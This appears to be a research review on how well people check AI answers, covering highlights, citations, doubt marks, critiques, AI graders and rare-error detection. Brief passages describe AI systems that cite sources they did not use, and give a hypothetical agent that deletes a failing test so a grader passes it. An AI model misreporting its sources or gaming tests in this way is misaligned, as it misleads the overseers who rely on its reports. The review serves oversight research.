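One kind of highlight came from attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word. Another came from LIME, a method that hides different words and records how the output changes. On film reviews, attention matched the human marks better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where random highlights scored 0.259). But deleting the words that LIME picked lowered the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129). On reports of clinical trials, attention matched the human marks far better than any other method, and deleting the words it picked made no difference at all to the model's confidence. (That model was poor at its task,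 so it may not have been using any of the text very well.)

A reviewer would probably approve of the attention highlights because they match what a person would have marked. But the reviewer would be judging how the passage relates to the answer, which does not depend on what happened inside the model.

One remedy is to let the judging network see only the selected passage, so it can't rely on anything else. DeYoung and colleagues treat passages used this way as faithful by construction. But the network that selects the passage has read the whole document, and the passage doesn't show why it was selected.

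### Citations added after the fact

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped to produce it. A model can answer from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any page that agrees. It may also cite a page on Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there. An unfaithful citation can therefore be good evidence, but adding sources after answering from memory also produces citations that don't support the statement.

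Wallat and colleagues looked for this habit in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took short phrases from its answers, usually two to four word-pieces long, added them to the end of other documents, and asked the same questions again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence for an answer, so a model that relied on content should not have cited the altered documents because of it.

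When they pasted the phrase into a random document, the model cited that document in 12 percent of cases. The rate was 57 percent for documents that were relevant to the question but that the model had not cited before, and 55 percent for documents it had first cited for something else.

The paper's abstract says that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the success rate of a trap that the researchers set in one kind of document, so it can't show what share of ordinary citations the model adds afterwards. Adding text to a relevant document may also have given the model a better reason to cite it. Still, the gap between random and relevant documents suggests that the model cites documents that are on the right topic and contain the right words, and a hurried reviewer will often accept such documents too.

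Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to stop after-the-fact citation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents trained by reinforcement learning with the untrained model they started from. The agents' rates of after-the-fact citation differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. The training rewarded correct answers but did not penalize citing the wrong passage. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model and found that its choice to cite a passage can be separated from whether it took the statement from that passage.

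By Fok and Weld's argument, it matters very little whether the AI based its answer on the cited report, as long as the engineer reads each cited passage in context. But after twenty good citations, the engineer may naturally conclude that the AI bases its answers on the reports, and approve the twenty-first without reading it. If the AI was in fact answering from its general knowledge of old bridges, those twenty citations are poor evidence about its answer on an unusual bridge.

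### Useful and useless highlights

Passages that don't support the AI's judgment should be the easiest to catch, but catching them takes effort. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested highlights of varying quality. Online workers read research abstracts and decided whether the study involved older adults or, in a separate task, technology for online social interaction. Others decided whether a product review was about a book. The workers saw no AI verdict, so the results show how the highlights alone affected accuracy, not how they affected the catch rate.

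Earlier workers made the highlights, and two researchers rated each one as useful if it could help with the decision, or useless if it was neutral or could lead a worker to the wrong answer. In the main experiment, 1,337 workers gave about 14,000 judgments. Depending on the group, useful highlights appeared on none, 33 percent, 66 percent or all of the documents. Another group saw all the available highlights combined, with darker shading where more people had marked the same words, and a control group saw no highlights.

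| | Older adults | Social technology | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy, no highlights | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| Median accuracy, all highlights useful | 78% | 67% | 94% |
| Median seconds, no highlights | 12.75 | 32.52 | 15.62 |
| Median seconds, fastest highlighted group | 12.41 (combined) | 18.51 (none useful) | 9.45 (all useful) |

Compared with no highlights, good highlights made workers much faster on two of the three tasks but did not make them significantly more accurate, even on the first task. The gain in speed supports the hopeful view of pointers, at least for highlights that people have chosen well.

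Poor highlights did harm accuracy. On the social technology task, workers whose highlights were all useless were significantly less accurate than workers whose highlights were all useful. On abstracts with a highlight that the researchers had rated as actively misleading, the workers' F1 score, which combines how many relevant abstracts they found with how many of their picks were relevant, was between 0.18 and 0.55, compared with 0.72 for workers without highlights. (F1 also depends on how many of the abstracts in a group are relevant, so the comparison is rough.)

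Mixing useful and useless highlights was sometimes worse than showing only useless ones. On book reviews, the group with 33 percent useful highlights was less accurate than every other group, including the one with no useful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues think workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them and looked elsewhere, which would explain why they were also quicker than the 33 percent group. This can't fully explain the results, because on the social technology task the group with only useless highlights was fast but inaccurate. Still, the book review result is worrying for citations, because real tools nearly always give a mixture of useful and useless ones.

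In a second experiment with long abstracts, where 83 percent of the highlights were useful, workers took 34 to 44 percent less time and were no less accurate. They were also more willing to do the work. When each page held six abstracts, 41 percent of the workers assigned to the highlighted version took the task, compared with 23 percent of those assigned to the plain version.

The third experiment used highlights from three programs of the time. The researchers rated only 18 to 62 percent of these highlights as useful, and workers had lower F1 scores with highlights from any single program than with none. Two of the programs summarised the text without regard to the question. The third, a question-answering model, highlighted something even when the document held no evidence, such as the closest match in an abstract that had nothing to do with social technology. Newer models should choose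 better, but any tool that must always produce a passage will produce an unsupportive one when the source doesn't mention the matter.

### Excerpts chosen to persuade

Selective quotation is the hardest case to test, because an experimenter needs genuine quotations that support a wrong answer. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to find such quotations in stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, each using up to three excerpts and a short argument. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

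One question asked what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a smart bar would treat him as a celebrity. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed to Si's behaviour at a banquet in his honour and quoted a line saying he would have preferred something more tangible than a gold watch. The line is in the story, but it shows that Si was practical, which a reader in a hurry could mistake for humility.

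The 194 judges had 90 seconds to consult the story and choose between the two answers. Some had only the story, some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and some had the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story.

| | Story only | With excerpts | With excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (range over three sets of questions) | 62.5–70.2% | 72.3–74.0% | 67.7–71.7% |
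| Median seconds | 69 | 54 | 57 |

Judges were faster and more accurate with the excerpts, although half of the excerpts were meant to mislead them. The arguments gave no further benefit. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), let the writers rebut each other, and judges did about as well with the arguments as without them. This agrees with DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, in which quotes alone helped more than quotes with an argument.

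The excerpts probably did little harm because each misleading set appeared beside an honest one. A judge who read the line about the gold watch could compare it with the scene in the bar. Unlike the engineer who sees only page 61, no judge saw only the excerpts for the wrong answer, so the experiment can't show how badly a one-sided selection would have misled people. But it suggests that a tool could reduce this risk by searching separately for the strongest passage against its own answer and displaying it beside the supporting passage.

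Each additional excerpt supporting an answer also raised the share of judges who chose it by 2.8 percentage points, or by 4.2 points when arguments were present. A tool that finds three passages for one answer and one against it will sway some reviewers by number alone. The comparison group had 90 seconds to skim a whole story, so the gain from excerpts is relative to hurried reading. A judge with an hour would presumably have done better than any of these groups.

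### How often current systems fail

Invented sources are still common, though the rate varies widely between systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Between 5 and 18 percent did not open, and 3 to 13 percent also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. The addresses with no record probably never existed, although the archive will have missed some real pages. The two agents that wrote long research reports invented addresses more than twice as often as ordinary chatbots with web search (10.7 against 4.8 percent).

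Dead links are also the easiest failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for testing links, the share of cited links confirmed dead fell from 5–16 percent to below 1 percent.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a harsher test, in which AI search tools had to find the source of a quotation. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. An ordinary Google search found every article in its first three results. However, tracing a quotation is a different task from citing a page the tool has just read, and all eight tools have changed since the test.

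People whose job is to check references still let invented ones through. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 published biomedical papers, all of which had passed peer review. Only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. In the courts, *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a database that listed 2,292 cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit has proposed requiring a human to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

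Citations that don't support the claim are much more common than invented ones. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50 and 90 percent of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.

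Newer models have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. A reviewer who opens a link and sees a relevant page therefore has little evidence that the page supports the claim.

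Support fell as the agents searched more. The table gives the share of cited claims that the source supported.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Their scoring may exaggerate it, because a citation at the end of a passage is applied to all the uncited sentences before it. In a long report, some of those sentences may not rely on that source. The scoring also counts uncertain cases as failures.

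Other studies report lower rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis by Xu and others that found about 11 percent of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported. *GauntletScore* reports unsupported-content rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent for the newest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models in October 2026, when the models were given the source document. Checking an answer about a single bridge report is more like this case than like a web search with 150 steps.

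The rates also depend on what counts as support, and experts disagree about that. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that, in an earlier version of the medical study by Wu and colleagues, the source-checking model's judgments matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

Selective passages are the least studied. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three systems in which several AI agents search the web and pass notes to an agent that writes the report. In two of the systems, the searching agents also copied out exact snippets. Removing the context had made 3.8 percent of the snippets misleading or impossible to interpret in one system and 6.4 percent in the other, or about seven snippets in each sample. The test was whether the full document supports the snippet as it stands. It may miss a sentence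 like the one on page 61, which is an accurate copy of what the consultants wrote there, so the true rate of selective quotation is probably higher.

The agents made many more mistakes when they rewrote material than when they copied it. In one system, 62 percent of the sentences in the searching agent's summaries of several pages had a fault, such as an unsupported claim or a missing citation. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the writing agent raw snippets instead of the searching agent's notes and told it to avoid uncited material, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percent.

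A true statement can have a bad citation, so these rates don't measure how often the answers are wrong. Suppose an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the cited passage fails to support 27 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who rejects every unsupported answer will catch 80 percent of the errors but also reject 30 percent of the right answers, so 27 of the 35 rejections will be mistakes. A reviewer who learns of enough such mistakes will start to accept unsupported answers, and will then miss errors they could have caught from the passage alone.

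## Marks that show where the AI may be mistaken

The highlights in the engineer's file have so far supported the AI's answer. A doubt mark, such as the wavy line under "within two years", shows the engineer which part of the answer to check, but not where in the report to look.

Doubt marks could help a reviewer be strict with marked statements and lenient with the rest. Suppose 900 of an AI's 1,000 statements are right, and the software marks 70 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Right statements outnumber wrong ones by 9 to 1 overall, but by only 1.3 to 1 among marked statements and by 27 to 1 among unmarked ones. Under the standard rule for setting a cut-off, a reviewer who considers accepting a wrong statement as bad as rejecting a right one should reject a marked statement on slight evidence of error, but an unmarked one only on strong evidence.

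In another invented example, a reviewer without marks rejects 60 percent of wrong statements and 20 percent of right ones. With marks, the reviewer is no better at judging any single statement (d′ stays at about 1.1), but rejects marked statements more readily and unmarked ones less readily. The reviewer rejects 80 percent of wrong statements and 40 percent of right ones when they are marked, and 30 percent of wrong statements and 5 percent of right ones when they are not.

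| | No marks | Marks as above | Marks on a random tenth of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements caught | 60% | 65% | 35% |
| Right statements rejected | 20% | 9% | 9% |

Well-placed marks improve both figures. Random marks do serious harm, because the reviewer checks the unmarked 90 percent less carefully even though errors are just as likely there. Even with well-placed marks, the reviewer misses 70 percent of the unmarked errors, compared with 40 percent without marks.

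*SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring the uncertainty of each part of an answer, warns that readers may "reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked". It also explains that methods that look for disagreement among repeated answers won't mark a false claim if the model makes it every time.

### Red figures in an AI search tool

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space, measured with the seats folded down, relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 online workers each made five choices using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences without citing sources. The last choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tended to give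 the cargo space with the seats up.

The AI group had 51 people. The published statistics imply that the analysis included about 29 in the other group.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Accuracy, first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy, last choice | 93% | 47% |

The 47 percent figure overstates how watchful people were. On the last choice, all 27 people who received a wrong answer from the tool chose the wrong vehicle. The 24 who chose correctly had received correct information. Some of them had put the question in their own words instead of pasting it in, and others had made several smaller searches. People in the AI group still rated their results as reliable as the search engine group rated theirs.

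In the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues assigned 120 people to three groups to test whether colour would help. Everyone made three choices with the same AI tool, now built on GPT-3 because that model gave access to the probability of each word. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. Another group saw the same red marks and the remaining measurements in green. The third group saw no colour.

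| | No colour | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, third choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Searches, each of the first two choices | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Searches, third choice | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

All three groups were highly accurate on the first two choices, where the AI was usually right. On the third, where its first answer was often wrong, people with colours were roughly twice as accurate as people without, and took significantly longer. The first two choices took 3.3 and 1.8 minutes on average. On those, the red-and-green group was significantly slower than the group without colour, but the red-only group was not. The extra time therefore went mostly to the choice where the AI was often wrong, which is consistent with the argument for doubt marks.

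Many people still ignored the coloured marks. On the third choice, 31 people in the groups shown them began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly. They made only 15 useful follow-up searches, and at least half of them accepted the first answer.

The design also made the colours more likely to help. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a third task in which the wrong measurements were likely to have low probabilities, so the red usually marked actual errors. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one of that task. Anyone who asked again therefore got the correct measurements, whereas a real tool might repeat its mistake.

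Little is known about what happens when the colour is missing or misleading. Leaving right figures uncoloured did no harm in the red-only group, which was as accurate as the others on the first two choices. But Spatharioti and colleagues give no separate results for wrong figures without red or right figures with it. A wrong figure in green is the most worrying case, because the software would then be marking an error as reliable.

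### Improbable words are not always mistakes

When a model states a vehicle's cargo space, a low probability on the figure is a reasonable warning that it may be wrong, because there is only one correct value. Low probability is a less reliable warning in ordinary prose, where a model may give "near" a low probability only because "beside" would have done just as well.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups of about 100 people answered law school admission questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37 percent, and in pink if the probability was between about 37 and 61 percent. Another group saw no marks but read a general warning that began "Remember to verify this information".

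Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One of the four groups saw each word on a red background, with darker red for less probable words. People could also follow links or search the web.

| | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) | d′ (derived) | c (derived; lower is stricter) |
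|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions, no marks | 44% | 34% | about 0.25 | about 0.28 |
| Law questions, marked words | 62% | 48% | about 0.35 | about −0.13 |
| Law questions, general warning | 56% | 29% | about 0.70 | about 0.20 |
| Medical questions, no marks | 48% | 17% | about 0.90 | about 0.49 |
| Medical questions, shaded words | 43% | 11% | about 1.00 | about 0.70 |

(The law figures cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.)

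On the law questions, the marks led people to reject more advice, both good and bad. Only the increase in bad advice rejected was statistically significant, but the increase for good advice was similar in size, and d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, hardly changed. People also spent longer on the advice and found it less helpful. The general warning, which didn't point to any specific part of the advice, seems to have improved their judgment more and took almost no extra time.

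The shading had the reverse effect on the medical questions, where people agreed with the AI significantly more often, by about six points whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy and time did not change significantly. The results may conflict because people had already answered the law questions themselves, so a few red words gave them an excuse to keep their own answer. People facing an unfamiliar medical question had no answer of their own to keep, and a page of mostly pale text may have looked reassuring. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

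Villavicencio and colleagues gave another group a diagram of the AI's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. They agreed with the AI no more often than people without scores, but they clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They seem to have used the scores instead of checking, although marks of doubt are supposed to prompt checks.

### Marking what people would change

If improbability is a poor guide to mistakes, developers could instead mark what a person would probably correct. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of marks with 30 programmers at a large technology company. The AI model Codex had written flawed Python programs for three short exercises. Each programmer repaired one program without marks, one with marks on improbable code, and one with marks on code that other programmers were likely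 to edit.

The researchers identified the likely edits by having six people repair each program beforehand and marking whatever at least four of them had changed. They set the thresholds so that both methods marked about the same amount of text, 205 characters for the improbable code and 203 for the likely edits.

| | No marks | Improbable code | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
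| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked pieces that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same pieces changed by people who saw no marks | – | 23% | 47% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit marks than with the improbability marks, but the speed advantage over no marks was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). The differences in tests passed were not significant. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, because 70 percent of programmers ran out of time with no marks or with improbability marks, compared with 44 percent with likely-edit marks.

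The improbability marks fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", and even on a comment. They missed "end", which Codex had put after each block although Python doesn't use it. One programmer said there were so many of these marks that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The bottom rows of the table support this, since people changed improbable code about as often with a mark as without one.

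The likely-edit marks were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had repaired the same programs. They show what well-placed marks could achieve, but a product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet.

Even these marks did not cover every error. In one exercise, the only mark was on a surplus "0". Deleting it made the program pass every test the programmers could run, but the program still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers with this mark left the second error in place, as did three of ten with improbability marks and two of eleven with no marks, so the mark doesn't seem to have made the oversight more common. The three who had it submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those who made the same mistake with improbability marks and 7.5 minutes for those with no marks. They may have stopped looking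 once they had fixed the marked problem, but with only eight people across the three groups, the difference could be due to chance.

Better-placed marks may matter less to people who read everything anyway. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional translators corrected machine translations in which likely errors were marked. Marks placed by people brought only limited gains over automatic ones, and the translators rated the two similarly. Translators have to compare every sentence with the original, so marks can save them little searching. Marked phrases likewise saved Snapchat's moderators little time on short posts.

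### Colours and trust in a half-wrong answer

Some tools colour each phrase by how well it agrees with a source document, from red for a contradiction to green for full agreement, so they mark both doubt and support. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested such colours with 208 IBM employees in two experiments of 104 people each. The experiments measured trust, preference and how easy people thought it was to check the answer. Nobody had to find an error, so the results don't show what share of errors people would catch.

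In the first experiment, all participants saw the same answer about Beyoncé's films beside a paragraph from Wikipedia. About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary and swapped the years of two films. Participants rated the plain version first and then six coloured or numbered versions. The second experiment used a medical question and a personnel question.

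| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain answer | Every phrase coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.31 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 5.03 (not significant) |

People liked the coloured phrases best, but the second experiment did not clearly replicate the finding that checking felt easier. In that experiment, colouring single words made checking feel significantly harder, perhaps because the answers had more words to colour.

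Trust in the AI rose although the answer was just as wrong as before. This could be sensible if people were crediting the system for exposing its own errors. Do and colleagues argue that the colours adjusted trust in the right direction, because people who had first rated the answer as accurate lowered their trust and the others raised it. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated it as accurate. People whose first ratings are unusually high or low also tend to give more average ratings the second time, whatever they see in between.

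The colours were also always correct or nearly so, because the researchers assigned them by hand in the first experiment and calculated them from a known correct answer in the second. A real tool would sometimes colour an error green. Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) report in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, an earlier account of the Beyoncé experiment, that trust also rose when the software highlighted or numbered the source passages behind the answer. Those marks didn't indicate where the answer might be wrong, so a rise in trust can't be evidence that people had noticed the errors.

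### Comments attached to lines of code

Colouring a word doesn't show what might be wrong with it. One of the programmers who tried the likely-edit marks complained of not knowing whether to delete the marked code or add to it. A critique solves this by quoting a passage and describing the suspected problem.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write such critiques of ChatGPT's code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe them, then trained the critic on people's ratings of its comments. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT quoted the check and pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. The critique also exaggerated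 several minor issues.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. It also invented more problems. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a spurious one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

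predicted quality + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a bonus for length. Raising λ took the average critique from two quoted passages to five, which caught more bugs and produced more false alarms. They did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them but less often added their own. Their final reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented problems and quibbles than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the reviews of people working alone. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who edited ChatGPT's code reviews also often deleted comments but less often added their own.

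The rise in both catches and false alarms could mean only that reviewers had become stricter. One way to rule this out is to show people a working solution and a broken one and ask which is which, because being suspicious of both doesn't help. McAleese and colleagues tried this with difficult competition problems and a 20-minute limit. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve people's choices, mainly because the critic missed the bugs.

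They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem and a second reviewer read its critique, that reviewer substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so in 6 percent. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have lowered their ratings because of problems the critic invented.

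CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 generation, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models. But any critic that reports less likely bugs will still find more real ones and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues also used short programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines, where there may be no single passage to quote.

### Quoted lines from an AI grader

By 2026, researchers were using similar models to grade AI agents, which carry out long tasks and leave a transcript of every step. A person checking a grade against the transcript has the same problem as the engineer with the bridge report, so some graders have to quote the lines behind each verdict or cite them by number.

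*Reveree* (2026) tests how well agents can work out what an unfamiliar program does, and it requires its AI grader to cite part of the transcript for every verdict. A human expert labelled 15 transcripts and agreed with the grader on 53 of 60 decisions. In six of the seven disagreements, the grader refused credit that the expert gave. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) had four people assess 60 pieces of an agent's office work without seeing the grader's verdicts, and 112 of their 120 assessments matched those verdicts. Both studies measure the grader against human judgment, not how well a person checks a grade.

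In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), people saw the AI grader's verdict and the correct answer to each question. Both annotators rejected the verdict in only 3 of 300 cases. Without planted errors, we can't tell whether the grader was excellent or the annotators deferred to it. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, is closer to this section's question because its AI reviewers cite numbered actions and flag uncertain judgments. Several people examined all 144 transcripts, but the paper reports agreement between pairs of AI reviewers, not between AI reviewers and people.

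None of these projects measured how often people catch a wrong grade when they see the quoted lines, or whether they would catch more without them. The nearest evidence is the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, in which quotes shown with an argument and a verdict lowered the catch rate. Transcripts may be even harder to check, because a quote can be accurate when the grade is wrong. For example, a grader might pass an agent for repairing a program and quote the line where every test succeeded, even though the agent had deleted the failing test 200 lines earlier.

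## Rare errors and routine work

In most experiments on checking AI answers, 30 to 50 percent of the AI's judgments are wrong, because each participant has to see enough errors for researchers to measure how many they catch. In routine work, such as in an office or a hospital, the share may be a few percent or less, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

### The prevalence effect

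*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments with the same result for X-rayed bags, skin lesions, mammograms and road hazards.

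People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some AI failures are even rarer. If six women in a thousand have breast cancer and the AI fails to mark one cancer in ten, only 0.06 percent of mammograms contain an unmarked cancer. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about three of these a year.

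Haste explains some of these misses, since people say "nothing there" sooner when targets are rare. But the effect remained when experimenters told people to slow down or made them wait before answering. People also miss some targets by pressing the wrong key, and letting them correct their last answer reduced the misses but did not eliminate them. The remaining misses seem to occur both because people stop searching before their eyes reach the target and because they become less willing to call a doubtful object a target. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and others, sensitivity (d′) stayed the same as targets became rarer, and only the criterion for reporting a target changed.

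It is reasonable for reviewers to move their criterion and accept answers more readily when errors are rarer, but they then miss a larger share of the errors. A fall from 93 to 70 percent of targets found, with d′ unchanged, means that the criterion moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. If the students who checked answers for Nguyen and colleagues had moved theirs as far, their catch rate would have dropped from 55 to about 20 percent with colour-coding and from 72 to about 36 percent without it. They would also have rejected only 2 to 4 percent of the right answers. This estimate is rough, because reading a short answer differs from searching a picture, but it suggests that the catch rate in an office where errors are rare may be far below one measured with 50 percent errors.

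Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, readers missed 30 percent of these cancers during routine screening, while radiologists who read the same 100 cases in a single session missed 12 percent. Kunar and colleagues also cite clinical studies that found no such effect. In one, from 2003, Gur and others varied how common several chest abnormalities were and saw hardly any change in performance. However, they measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which ignores where a reader sets the cut-off, so it would not have shown a change in how strict readers were.

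### Red boxes on rare cancers

Kunar and colleagues then tested whether computer marks help people find rare cancers. They pasted a cancer into real mammograms and had young adults, not radiologists, search for it. One group of 24 searched without marks, and another 24 saw a red box on some images. Of the images with a cancer, 60 percent had a box around it, 20 percent had a box in the wrong place, and 20 percent had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. Each person in the second group searched 5,000 images, of which 2 percent, or 100, had a cancer.

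| Share of cancers missed | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (first group) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| All cancers with the aid (derived) | 0.9% | 11.5% |

When half of the images contained cancer, the aid's failures did almost no damage, so testing only at that rate would have suggested that people cope well with missing marks. When 2 percent contained cancer, people missed a quarter of the unboxed cancers, significantly more than people without the aid. Weighted by how often each case arose, the losses cancelled out the gains. On these figures, the aid would have to box about 69 percent of cancers correctly to break even, assuming that its failures were still split evenly between missing and misplaced boxes.

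Having no box was worse than having one in the wrong place, seemingly because people took any box, even a wrong one, as a reason to look a little longer and moved on sooner without one. When cancer was rare, about one boxed image in 16 contained a cancer, compared with one unboxed image in 188. People spent 0.75 seconds on healthy images with a box and 0.67 seconds on those without. The radiologists in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment also seem to have suffered more from missing marks than from misplaced ones.

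The boxes did more good when the search was harder. In two further experiments, people had to look for any of eight masses, four of them cancerous. When each kind of mass was rare, people without boxes missed 20 percent of the cancers. People with boxes missed about 10 percent overall, even though they missed 24 percent of the cancers that lay outside a box. But they also reported a mass in about 36 percent of the healthy images, up from 13 percent. The derived d′ falls from about 2.0 to 1.6, so the boxes probably made people readier to report a mass without making them better at recognising one. (These were again separate groups of 24, and individuals varied widely in their false alarms.)

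Warnings don't fix the misses when cancers are rare, although in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings reduced false alarms at any prevalence. Test cases look more promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) mixed test images with known targets into a letter-search task and told people afterwards how they had done. Misses fell, though the benefit depended on how often the same kind of target had appeared in the test images. An office could plant wrong AI answers among the real ones, but planting only wrong dates would probably do little to help people notice missing conditions.

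### The same mammograms, common and rare cancers

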